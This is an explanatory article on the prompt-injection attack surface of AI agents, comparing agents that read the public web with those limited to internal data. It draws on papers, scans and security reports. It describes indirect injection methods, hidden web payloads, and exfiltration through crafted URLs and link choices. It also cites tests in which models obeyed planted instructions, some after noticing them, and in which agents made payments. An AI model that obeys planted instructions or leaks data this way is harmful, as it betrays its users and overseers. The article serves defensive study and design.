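# The attack surface of AI agents that read the public web, compared with agents limited to internal data

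## What an agent reads and who can write it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as search, file access or email. Whereas a chatbot replies to what its user types, an agent also opens documents and web pages and acts on what it finds there by sending messages, filling in forms or changing records. Companies use agents to answer staff questions from internal files, sort incoming mail and research products. Some agents can read any public website, while others read only data that the organisation running them holds.

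The difference affects security because the text an agent reads can mislead it or take control of it. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges this surface. For example, memory that lasts between sessions can carry planted text into later work, and tools can let an agent act on malicious instructions. An agent's exposure therefore depends on how much text it reads and who was able to write that text.

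### How text reaches the model

Many agents work in a loop that researchers call ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) sets out the loop in a few lines of code. The program takes in the current page or tool result and gives it to the language model, along with the user's goal and the history so far. The model returns an action, and the program executes it and adds it to the history. The loop repeats until the task is done.

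Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing company asks a purchasing assistant to find and recommend a supplier of protective gear for 200 workers. The developer's standing instructions set the format of a recommendation and list the files the assistant may open, including a confidential budget. On its first pass through the loop, the model opens the budget, and the figures go into the history. On the next pass, it looks up suppliers, and their product descriptions go in too. A few passes later, the model is choosing its next action based on a single text that contains the developer's instructions, the buyer's request, the budget and several suppliers' product descriptions.

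That single text is the model's context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes it as one flat sequence with no structural boundary between instructions and data, and adds that a model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from once several sources share the context. Developers try to separate instructions from data by wrapping each passage in tags that mark it as the developer's, the user's, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tool tag is supposed to mean that the model should use the content but never obey it.

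Ye and colleagues tested whether models respect the tags. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier gave passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the style of the text outweighed its label. The gardening test used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, but text written like a user's message gave a similar result inside tool tags in other models.

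In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything that came before. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close this gap completely. He recommends that designers rely on limits in the ordinary software around the model, which can still refuse to carry out an action.

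### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and covers attacks in which a model follows instructions in text that has no authority over it. *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes two forms by the attacker's position. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types an instruction meant to override the developer's rules. For example, an employee might word a request so that the purchasing assistant reveals a budget the employee is not allowed to see. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker has placed instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A supplier could do this by hiding a command in a product description, without needing access to the assistant.

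Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on OpenAI models, gave them tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory, and fed them prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in the comments of a web page that its browser sidebar could read. The planted text steered the model in both settings. In the mock application with a memory, the model stored part of the planted text, which influenced it again when it read its notes in a later session.

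Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not try to measure how often they would work, and the models they used have long since been replaced. Their account of how hostile text reaches a model is less dated. It lists public pages that a search would retrieve, emails sent to an assistant, and text that users copy from a website and paste in. They also pointed out that a model without internet access is open to the same attack if someone can tamper with the files it reads.

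### Hijacked actions and misled conclusions

Hostile text can make the purchasing assistant do something nobody asked for, such as emailing the budget to a supplier. It can also make the assistant recommend the wrong firm while still carrying out the search and comparison the buyer wanted. Piet and colleagues call the first control-flow hijacking and the second outcome manipulation. Greshake and colleagues had already distinguished a malicious side task from interference with the model's primary task. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports a similar split, between content that targets an agent's reasoning and content that targets its actions.

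An injected command can mislead an agent's conclusions as well as hijack its actions. For example, a seller can plant a command telling the assistant to rank the seller's gloves first, which is prompt injection. The seller can also mislead the assistant by publishing invented test results without any command. This is instruction-free manipulation, and a filter that searches for instructions will not detect it.

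Researchers disagree about whether content that would also deceive a human reader counts as an attack on the agent. Piet and colleagues exclude it. In their example, a review that tells a shopping agent to ignore the user's price limit is in scope, but a batch of glowing reviews for the second-best headphones is not. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such content. It studies agents that read many web pages and write cited reports, which users tend to treat as finished research.

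The narrower definition suits Piet and colleagues, who are proposing a safer architecture, because a fake review isn't the fault of any architecture. The wider one seems more useful to a company deciding what its assistant may read, since the company loses the same money whether a command or a lie produced the recommendation. A research agent is also meant to read pages its user will never open, which weakens the defence that a human would have been fooled too. A buyer who visited a supplier's site might notice something wrong with it, which is much harder to do from one line in a summary.

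Luo and colleagues stress that a research agent decides what to look for next based on what it has already read. False content encountered early can therefore also misdirect the rest of the research, even if each later step is sensible given the one before. For example, if a supplier's page presents an invented certificate as the standard measure of quality for safety harnesses, the assistant may start searching for that certificate and mark down every competitor that lacks it.

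*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) highlights cases in which the attacker legitimately controls the content that describes its own product or website. For example, a gear supplier has every right to write its own catalogue and an obvious interest in how a customer's assistant interprets it.

### Three arrangements

Who can put text in front of the purchasing assistant depends on how the company sets it up.

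Suppose the assistant reads only what authenticated staff write, meaning people logged in with a company account. It sees the list of approved suppliers, the record of past orders and the budget. An outsider who wants to plant a sentence has to steal an account or win over an employee, so this staff-only agent is the least exposed to outsiders. It is also of limited use to the buyer, because it can choose only among suppliers the company already knows. Employees can still let in outside text without noticing. If an employee pastes a supplier's brochure into the approved list, the supplier's words appear there under the employee's name.

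Shared storage raises a similar problem. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) examines agents on high-performance computing clusters, the shared machines on which scientists run large simulations. Its threat model assumes that the user is legitimate and the agent's access rights are correct. The attacker can only influence what the agent reads, such as a simulation log, a README file, a shared scratch folder or a message from another agent. Folder permissions control who can open a folder or save to it, but they don't show where each line of a log came from.

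If the purchasing assistant also reads the mailbox where suppliers send quotes and the portal where they upload brochures, anyone who knows the address can write to it. Everything still sits on the company's own servers, and the company may still describe the assistant as internal. This mixed-source assistant is an internal-data agent whose data comes partly from outsiders. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an adversary who "controls content, not code", and lists email bodies, support tickets, product descriptions and web pages as examples of such content. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant can get an instruction to the model by hiding it in a CV and applying for a job.

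The people who can write to a mixed-source assistant may also differ in what they are entitled to know. *GreyZone* (2026) gives the example of a collaboration agent that may read private information to help an authorised user but must not disclose it to another participant. The purchasing assistant is in much the same position when it reads a supplier's reply with the budget open.

"Internal" describes where data is stored, not where it came from or who could write or alter it. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person who did not own the agent got it to save a link to a document of rules in its own memory file. The memory file belonged to the agent, but the document was on a public code-sharing site, where the outsider could keep editing it after the agent had accepted it. By checking the memory file on the day the link was saved, the owner could not have learned what the rules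 would contain a week later.

Neither where the model runs nor where the files are stored determines whether an attacker can write what an agent reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, a 2026 post by the browser company Brave, describes a cloud service that browses the web for agents and an autocomplete program that runs entirely on the user's computer. Text in a web page redirected the cloud service, and text in a local document altered the autocomplete program's suggestions. The consequences were very different because the cloud service acted by itself, while the autocomplete program could only suggest words that the user had to accept with a keystroke.

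In the last arrangement, the purchasing assistant searches the public web for gear suppliers and reads their sites, along with reviews and trade forums. It is now an open-web agent and can find suppliers that nobody at the company has heard of. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) treats web agents as a broad category that includes systems that navigate pages, chatbots with a search feature, and small custom tools that pull product data from listings.

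Anyone who can publish on the web can now get text to the assistant without contacting the company. Luo and colleagues grade these writers by what they control. Some can only publish their own pages and hope that a search engine ranks them. Others can add user-generated content, such as a forum comment or a wiki edit, to a page that searches already return, so they do not have to compete for rank. A third group can insert entries into the search results through advertising slots or a compromised search tool. The usual web attacker is at a disadvantage to a supplier who emails the company, because the attacker does not know what the agent will ask, while the supplier may be answering a question the buyer asked.

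Even one page can have many authors. Piet and colleagues describe a shop's product page that combines the seller's listing, customers' reviews, paid advertisements and the platform's own recommendations. A company may trust the shop without having vetted its reviewers. The agent cannot always skip the reviews, because its task may be to compare them.

The budget can be open in any of the three arrangements. Giving the assistant access to the web does not make the budget public. Whether a hostile page could get the figures out also depends on the assistant's outbound channels, the routes by which it can send data.

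### Text that nobody requested

Many assistants also read pages that nobody sent them to read. When a web address appears in a conversation, the software often fetches the page automatically and puts its title, description and an extract into the model's context. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack through this route implicit prompt injection and treats it as a subclass of indirect prompt injection. The user did not ask for the preview and may never see the part that carries the instruction, because page descriptions of this sort are written for machines. The attacker does not have to own the site, and Lan and colleagues mention advertising networks and user-generated content as other ways to get hostile text into a page's metadata.

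Link previews blur the boundary between the mixed-source assistant and the open-web agent, because they can bring in web text even when the assistant's list of tools shows no web access. Suppose the purchasing assistant has no search tool or browser, and a supplier emails a quote with a link to its catalogue. If the mail software previews links, text from the supplier's website enters the context along with the quote, and the supplier can change that text at any time before the software fetches it.

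## What the structure of the system implies

A developer can work out much of an agent's exposure before any attack, from the text it reads and the tools it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates injection analysis, which covers what can reach the agent, from containment, which covers the tools, data and services the agent can reach once an attacker has influenced it. Web access affects both, because a tool that fetches pages also sends requests to whoever runs those pages.

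### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, and the outbound channel sends the data to the attacker. The theft fails if a developer removes any one of the three.

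Suppose the purchasing assistant has the confidential budget open. A web tool supplies both missing conditions, because a supplier's page can contain the instruction and the assistant can leak the figures by including them in the address of the next page it requests. A mailbox also supplies both. As Willison points out, an attacker can email the assistant, and an assistant that can answer suppliers can also send them the budget. A mixed-source assistant with permission to send email therefore meets all three conditions without web access, while an open-web agent with no private files does not meet all three.

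Willison wants developers to remove a condition because he doesn't trust filters. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. The real figure may be higher, since attackers learn from their failures. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a test of 12 published defences by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, the attack success rate had been near zero.

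Anthropic has since challenged this pessimism. Willison (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned for its coding agent, Claude Code, running in a mode where software decides which actions to allow. The testers made 720 attempts based on 72 injection scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that the mode could stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions look routine. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The real limit is higher because attempts that share a scenario are not fully independent. The result is encouraging for coding agents, but it doesn't justify giving a web-browsing purchasing assistant control of a company's budget.

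It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has closed an outbound channel. Anthropic's chat assistant had a web tool that could not visit addresses the model made up, which should have kept the model from sending out private data by writing it into an address. However, the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. As Willison reports, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out its user's name by choosing links in order. Anthropic has closed this route, but the case shows that an agent that only reads web pages can send information out through its choice of what to read.

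### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta describes the theft of data, and a hijacked agent can do other damage, such as deleting records or placing an order. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to cover this. It builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for programmers working on the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had already compared with his own idea. Meta recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

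- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta uses "change state" to mean altering something through an action, such as overwriting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

Meta's examples correspond closely to the versions of the purchasing assistant. Its internal coding agent has B and C, and avoids A by filtering everything it reads by author. The staff-only assistant could work the same way. Meta's web research assistant has A and C, so it runs in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts and little private information. A purchasing assistant could search for suppliers under those conditions if it didn't open the budget. The third example, a travel assistant, has A and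 B. It searches the web and knows the user's details, but a person confirms every booking and the assistant cannot visit web addresses it has constructed itself.

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair to another. The purchasing assistant could research suppliers on the web, permanently lose its ability to communicate, and only then open the budget. A hostile page could not then make the assistant send the figures out, but the page's text would still be in the context and could still influence the recommendation.

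Under the rule, a single unvetted email and the entire public web both count as property A. A company can therefore use the rule to see that a mixed-source assistant is exposed, but not to measure how much more exposed the assistant becomes when it gains access to the web.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also relabelled the pairs as "lower risk". This definition of B answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because developers must judge which systems matter before counting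 properties. For example, a company account on a trade forum contains no secrets, but a hijacked agent could use it to insult a customer.

Memory also complicates the rule, which applies to a single session. A new session starts with a fresh context, but Greshake and colleagues showed that planted text can persist in an agent's notes and influence it later. Suppose the assistant browses the web on Monday without access to the budget, then on Tuesday opens the budget and emails a supplier without browsing. It appears to satisfy the rule on both days. But if it reads Monday's notes on Tuesday, it has all three properties, and the developer will notice only if they treat the agent's notes as untrusted input.

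Both frameworks largely miss cases where web content misleads an agent into a wrong conclusion. Meta says that its rule is not enough to prevent "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in an agent's answer. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a programming-language safeguard, seems too narrow in claiming that any prompt injection causing real harm must either move private data somewhere unauthorised or trigger a capability the agent was not given. A hidden command on a supplier's page could make the assistant recommend unsafe harnesses, and the buyer could order 200 of them, without any data leaking or any tool call being unauthorised.

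### The confusable deputy

These rules restrict the system around the model because the model itself cannot keep instructions separate from data, a point David C makes by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. He therefore proposes treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges induces a more privileged program to act for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use of a language model.

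He suggests estimating the impact by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also recommends a design principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this principle, the staff-only assistant keeps the privileges of staff. Once the assistant reads a supplier's quote, it should be able to do only what the company would let that supplier do. After it reads an open web page, it should have only the privileges of a stranger.

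Applying the principle strictly would stop the assistant from doing its job. To compare suppliers' prices with the budget, it has to see both, and no supplier is entitled to see the budget. A developer would have to split the work between separate models or have a person approve outgoing messages. The premise could also weaken with time, because David C is describing current models. Better training could make attacks rare enough to be acceptable for some uses, even if it never rules them out.

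### Which attackers remain without the web

Luo and colleagues' analysis of research agents allows a finer comparison, because it separates attackers by what they control. Luo and colleagues first identify five trust boundaries, the points at which information passes between parties that may not trust each other:

- B1 lies between the user and the agent, since a user may make a malicious request.
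- B2 lies between the agent and the search engines and web pages it consults. They consider this the widest boundary and the most studied.
- B3 is where outsiders can insert search results or observe the agent's queries.
- B4 lies inside the agent, where what it has already read shapes what it looks for next.
- B5 lies between the finished report and the people or programs that rely on it.

Removing the web closes most of B2 and B3, although a supplier mailbox opens a smaller version of B2. The other boundaries stay. A false statement in an internal file can still misdirect the assistant's research, and the buyer may still accept the report without checking it.

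Luo and colleagues also define seven attacker levels, from C0 to C6, for agents that use the open web. Applying their definitions to the purchasing assistant without web access gives the last two columns below.

| Level | What the attacker controls | Staff-only assistant | Mixed-source assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: the agent makes its own error, such as inventing a reference | Remains | Remains |
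| C1 | Their own web pages | Gone | Returns as emails and uploaded brochures |
| C2 | Edits to pages that other people run | Gone for outsiders | Remains if outsiders can edit shared documents |
| C3 | Places in the search results | Remains only through a compromised internal search tool | Same |
| C4 | Requests made directly to the agent | Remains, but limited to staff | Remains for anyone allowed to use the assistant |
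| C5 | A view of the agent's queries or network traffic | Much reduced | Reduced, though suppliers see any emails it sends |
| C6 | Search services, crawlers, tool servers or sub-agents | Remains for tool servers and sub-agents | Same |

Going offline therefore excludes the ordinary web publisher, the attacker researchers have studied most. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 23 considered an attacker at C1 and none at C6. These counts are weak evidence of how safe internal agents are, because the review left out studies that dealt only with closed collections of documents and so was bound to contain more evidence about the web.

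The remaining attackers may also know more about the question being asked. Luo and colleagues note that research on poisoning private document collections usually assumes the attacker knows the question, whereas a web attacker knows at most the topic. The first assumption fits a supplier replying to an enquiry from the assistant.

### The chance of meeting a hostile page

None of this gives a probability, but a simple calculation does. Let h be the share of web pages that contain hostile text, and let n be the number of pages an agent reads in one run. Each page is clean with probability 1 − h. If the pages are independent random draws from the web, all of them are clean with probability (1 − h)^n. The chance of meeting at least one hostile page is therefore:

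1 − (1 − h)^n

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found injected instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, which puts h at roughly 8 in a million. Commercial research agents can read hundreds of pages per run, so 200 is a reasonable value for n. The formula then gives a 0.16% chance of encountering an injection in a run. With h this small, the result is almost exactly n times h, so doubling the number of pages doubles the chance. An agent would need to read about 86,000 pages to have an even chance of encountering an injection.

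An agent that encounters an injection may still ignore it, so the result has to be multiplied by an attack success rate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that, across 13 models tested, compliance was at most 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% when pages kept their structure. At 8%, an agent would follow an injection in about 130 runs per million, compared with roughly 3 to 18 at the lower rates. A company that used the assistant 50 times on each of 250 working days would expect it to encounter an injection in about 20 runs a year and, at the 8% rate, to follow it in one or two of them.

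Agents do not draw pages at random, which makes these figures less reassuring. The injected pages are concentrated on 285 hosts, so most runs would encounter none and a few would encounter several. Search engines also select pages by topic and rank. A buyer's question about safety gloves might return the same few dozen pages every time, and the share of hostile pages among those could be zero or very high. The average for the whole web is almost no help in estimating that share.

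The larger problem is that an attacker can choose where to place the text. Someone who wants to influence glove purchases can edit a popular forum thread that appears in most searches for gloves, rather than a random page. Luo and colleagues describe WARP, a simulated attack on open-source research agents in which changing about 13 words on one frequently retrieved page reached between 57% and 76% of runs. For the formula to produce those figures with 200 random pages, roughly 1 in 240 to 1 in 140 of all pages on the web would have to be hostile.

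The 0.16% figure is an estimate of how often a run would encounter the injections already on the web, including many that site owners wrote to keep AI systems away. The 57–76% figure is an estimate of how often an attacker who has picked a topic could reach the agents researching it, which is more relevant to a company worried about a competitor or a dishonest supplier. WARP's altered text contained no instructions. Between 38% and 51% of the reports cited the altered page, and reaching an agent does not guarantee that its conclusion changes. A run's exposure is at least as high as the retrieval rate of the most popular page that an attacker has altered, even if the rest of the web is clean.

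The same reasoning applies to internal data. If the purchasing assistant reads every message in the supplier mailbox, an attacker who gets one message past the spam filter will almost certainly reach the assistant. The mailbox is much smaller than the web, with perhaps a few thousand messages compared with billions of pages, but that gives no protection when the assistant reads all of them.

### Reach and success

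The structure of a system shows who can reach an agent and what a successful attack could do, but not how many people will try or how often a particular model will accept claims or follow instructions it reads. Tests can also rank sources by risk differently than the structure suggests. In *ClawSafety* (2026), web pages were the hardest route for the attackers, who went through 23 designs before one worked, because the models gave more weight to local files than to web content. An agent with this tendency may reject a claim on a stranger's website and still accept it from a brochure that an employee has saved to a shared folder.

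## How much hostile text the public web contains

The exposure estimate of 0.16% per run depended on a single count of the injections already on the web, from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. In that paper, Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues searched an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They then validated the matches, which matters because an article that explains prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. After validation, 9,676 pages remained, and the estimate uses that count.

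Khodayari and colleagues also searched for more examples on Censys and Shodan, two services that index servers connected to the internet. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Because they searched specifically for injections, the larger sample is useful for describing what people write but not for estimating how common injections are.

Much of the text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections with nearly the same wording into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the instances. The most common template appears 3,504 times. A filter that recognised those 54 templates would catch almost everything in the collection, but it would be much less useful against someone trying to influence one company's purchasing assistant, who could write something new.

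### Who wrote it and why

In the Common Crawl part of the collection, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. People who contributed platform content, such as listings or profiles, placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%. For the purchasing assistant, this suggests that a supplier's own website is a more likely source of injected text than a stranger's comment on it. However, the archive holds little social media, so the figure for comments may be too low.

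Two of the researchers then labelled the injections by objective. One injection can have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system reading the page | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random, repeated or endless text |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this content or train on it |
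| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues classify an injection as defensive if it is meant to protect data or identify AI visitors. Some injections may do both, so between 4,093 and 7,189 instances are defensive, or 27% to 47% of the total.

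They class disruption as offensive, but some of it may be meant as defense. Its main targets are scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, and a site owner who tries to make a scraper output nonsense may only want it to go away. Such an instruction could still ruin a summary the purchasing assistant was writing, but it wouldn't give anyone the budget.

A purchasing company should worry most about the promotional injections. They appear on 1,257 pages, which would be only about one page in a million even if all of them came from Common Crawl. They also come from few sources. Two hosts account for 542 instances, all of them instructions for AI systems to cite those hosts.

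### Where the text sits and how long it stays

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person looking at the page. Of these injections, 7,887, or roughly half of the total, were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers do not display. Others were in comments in the page's code or in metadata for search engines. Some were in the page itself but hidden with styling, for example by matching the text to the background colour.

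The share hidden by styling may be slightly too high. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, an accessibility standard for ordinary text. Pale grey text can fail that standard and still be legible.

Hidden text matters only if the agent's software passes it to the model. Software that passes on only the body of a page discards the headers, and with them around half of the injections in the collection.

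Most of the affected pages had contained an injection for some time. Khodayari and colleagues looked in the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages that had injections in October 2025. They found an injection in 93.1% of the available copies from three months earlier, 77.3% from six months earlier and 65.8% from a year earlier. They checked only pages that still had an injection in October, so they missed pages whose injections had been removed before then.

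When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Some sites may have shown different content to the researchers' automated browser, although the team also checked pages in a normal browser.

The injection rate was low among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th. This should help the purchasing assistant if its search engine favours popular sites. However, shopping sites had raised rates even in some of the higher-ranked groups, as did sites about job listings, web hosting and phone services.

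### How page format affects compliance

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections they had found. They drew a random sample of 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one, which they supplied in four formats. They checked all 5,200 responses by hand and counted an injection as successful in a trial if the model followed it instead of summarising the page.

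Some pages were too long for some models, so those runs ended in errors. The last column leaves them out.

| Format | What the model received | Followed the injection | Errors | Followed, excluding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Text with all the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
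| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The errors lower the rates for HTML and raw responses but do not seem to explain the gap. Even without the failed runs, models followed injections in plain text almost three times as often as in HTML. This correction is rough, because small models had the highest error rate and were also the most likely to obey. Snapshots are a better comparison because they caused few errors, and their rate was still only 1.1%.

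Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to lost context. A model that receives the page's code can detect that a passage is in a comment or hidden by a style, which is a sign that something is wrong. Stripping out the code makes the same passage look like ordinary text.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) demonstrates this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page listed a subscription price of £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants, including one to say that the service was free. The text extractor dropped two instructions, one in a code comment and one in an image's description. The other four, including one in white text on a white background, reached the model as normal page text.

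Converting pages to plain text therefore removes some injections and makes others more convincing. If the sample of 100 included injections in comments or headers, the 3.9% figure understates how often models follow the ones that reach them.

Compliance also varied by model. Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in 5 of their 800 runs across all formats. They also pointed out the injection most often, in about a quarter of runs. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model identified the injection but still obeyed it.

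The trials tested models without tools rather than full agents, and a success could be as minor as a summary written in German. The results show that injections already on the web can change what a model writes, but not that they could make the purchasing assistant email its budget to a supplier. A full agent might be more or less susceptible, depending on its task and safeguards.

### Google's scan and the field reports

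In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify each passage by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

The genuine injections included pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep agents away and requests that AI summaries add useful context. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete the user's files. It judged that these came mostly from individual site owners experimenting or playing pranks, and saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

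Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, so the increase could be, for example, from 25 pages to 33. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in size between the monthly snapshots, which could account for part of the change. The trend is a good reason to repeat the October 2025 measurement, but it doesn't provide an updated rate.

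Security companies have published more alarming reports based on their own monitoring. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases and 22 techniques for writing or hiding an injection. In one case, the code of a scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed instance of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

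In Unit 42's monitoring data, 28.6% of injections aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to trigger unauthorised payments. These are shares of the injections the company detected, so without the number of pages it checked, they don't show how often an agent would encounter one.

Unit 42 also found that 37.8% of injections were in visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of 15,387 injections as visible. Part of this gap probably comes from different definitions of visible text. Unit 42 counts text in a page's footer as visible, while Khodayari and colleagues treat text outside the visible part of the browser window as hidden. Their collection also includes thousands of injections in headers, which Unit 42's breakdown does not list.

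In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten live pages that researchers at the security company Forcepoint verified. One contains step-by-step instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, which Sewani believes were intended for immediate use in an attack. The same site is among Unit 42's 12 cases, so the two reports are not fully independent. Sewani gives no example of an agent that made the payment.

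Some other injections look more like jokes. One would make an agent write a poem about corn, and another would fill its summary with the word "cows". Sewani argues that templates repeated across several sites suggest organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse but say their data does not show coordination. Their reading seems safer, because people copying a joke from one another would leave the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) also reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

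### What the scans miss

All of these counts are probably too low. The scans look for known phrases, so they miss instructions in unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search can miss non-English text and does not cover instructions inside images. Unit 42 also saw techniques that would defeat a phrase search, such as encoding the text, splitting a command across several parts of a page, or using a script to assemble it after the page loads.

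Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind logins, including most social media. A site can recognise an AI agent and serve hostile text only to that agent, so a crawler receives a harmless page. None of the scans counts manipulation that contains no instructions, because it has no telltale phrase to search for.

Google has reserved social media for a separate study, and no one seems to have published a measurement of the large platforms yet. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* covers 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 whose members are mostly AI agents. Its results are relevant to agents that read one another's posts, but they are a poor guide to what the purchasing assistant would find on a trade forum, where most of the writers are people.

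Even with a complete count, a company would not know how likely it is to be a target. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that offered programmers a fake software library. Its owner had filled the page with hidden keywords to raise its search ranking and added hidden step-by-step instructions for agents to pay a small "licence fee".

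Zscaler tested the page in an isolated environment on an agent with web browsing and payment tools. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the fee on the page, so there is no sign that the trick worked outside the test.

One such site has almost no effect on the average for the whole web, but it could matter a great deal to a programmer whose agent searches for the exact problem the page claims to solve. The effect in this test was also more serious than in the summarisation trials, because the models spent money.

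### Documents that outsiders send to an organisation

The amount of hostile text is harder to measure in internal data than on the public web, because researchers cannot crawl companies' mailboxes and shared folders. The closest comparison comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that an automated detector flagged hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was similar in the two datasets searched, at 1.19% and 0.91%.

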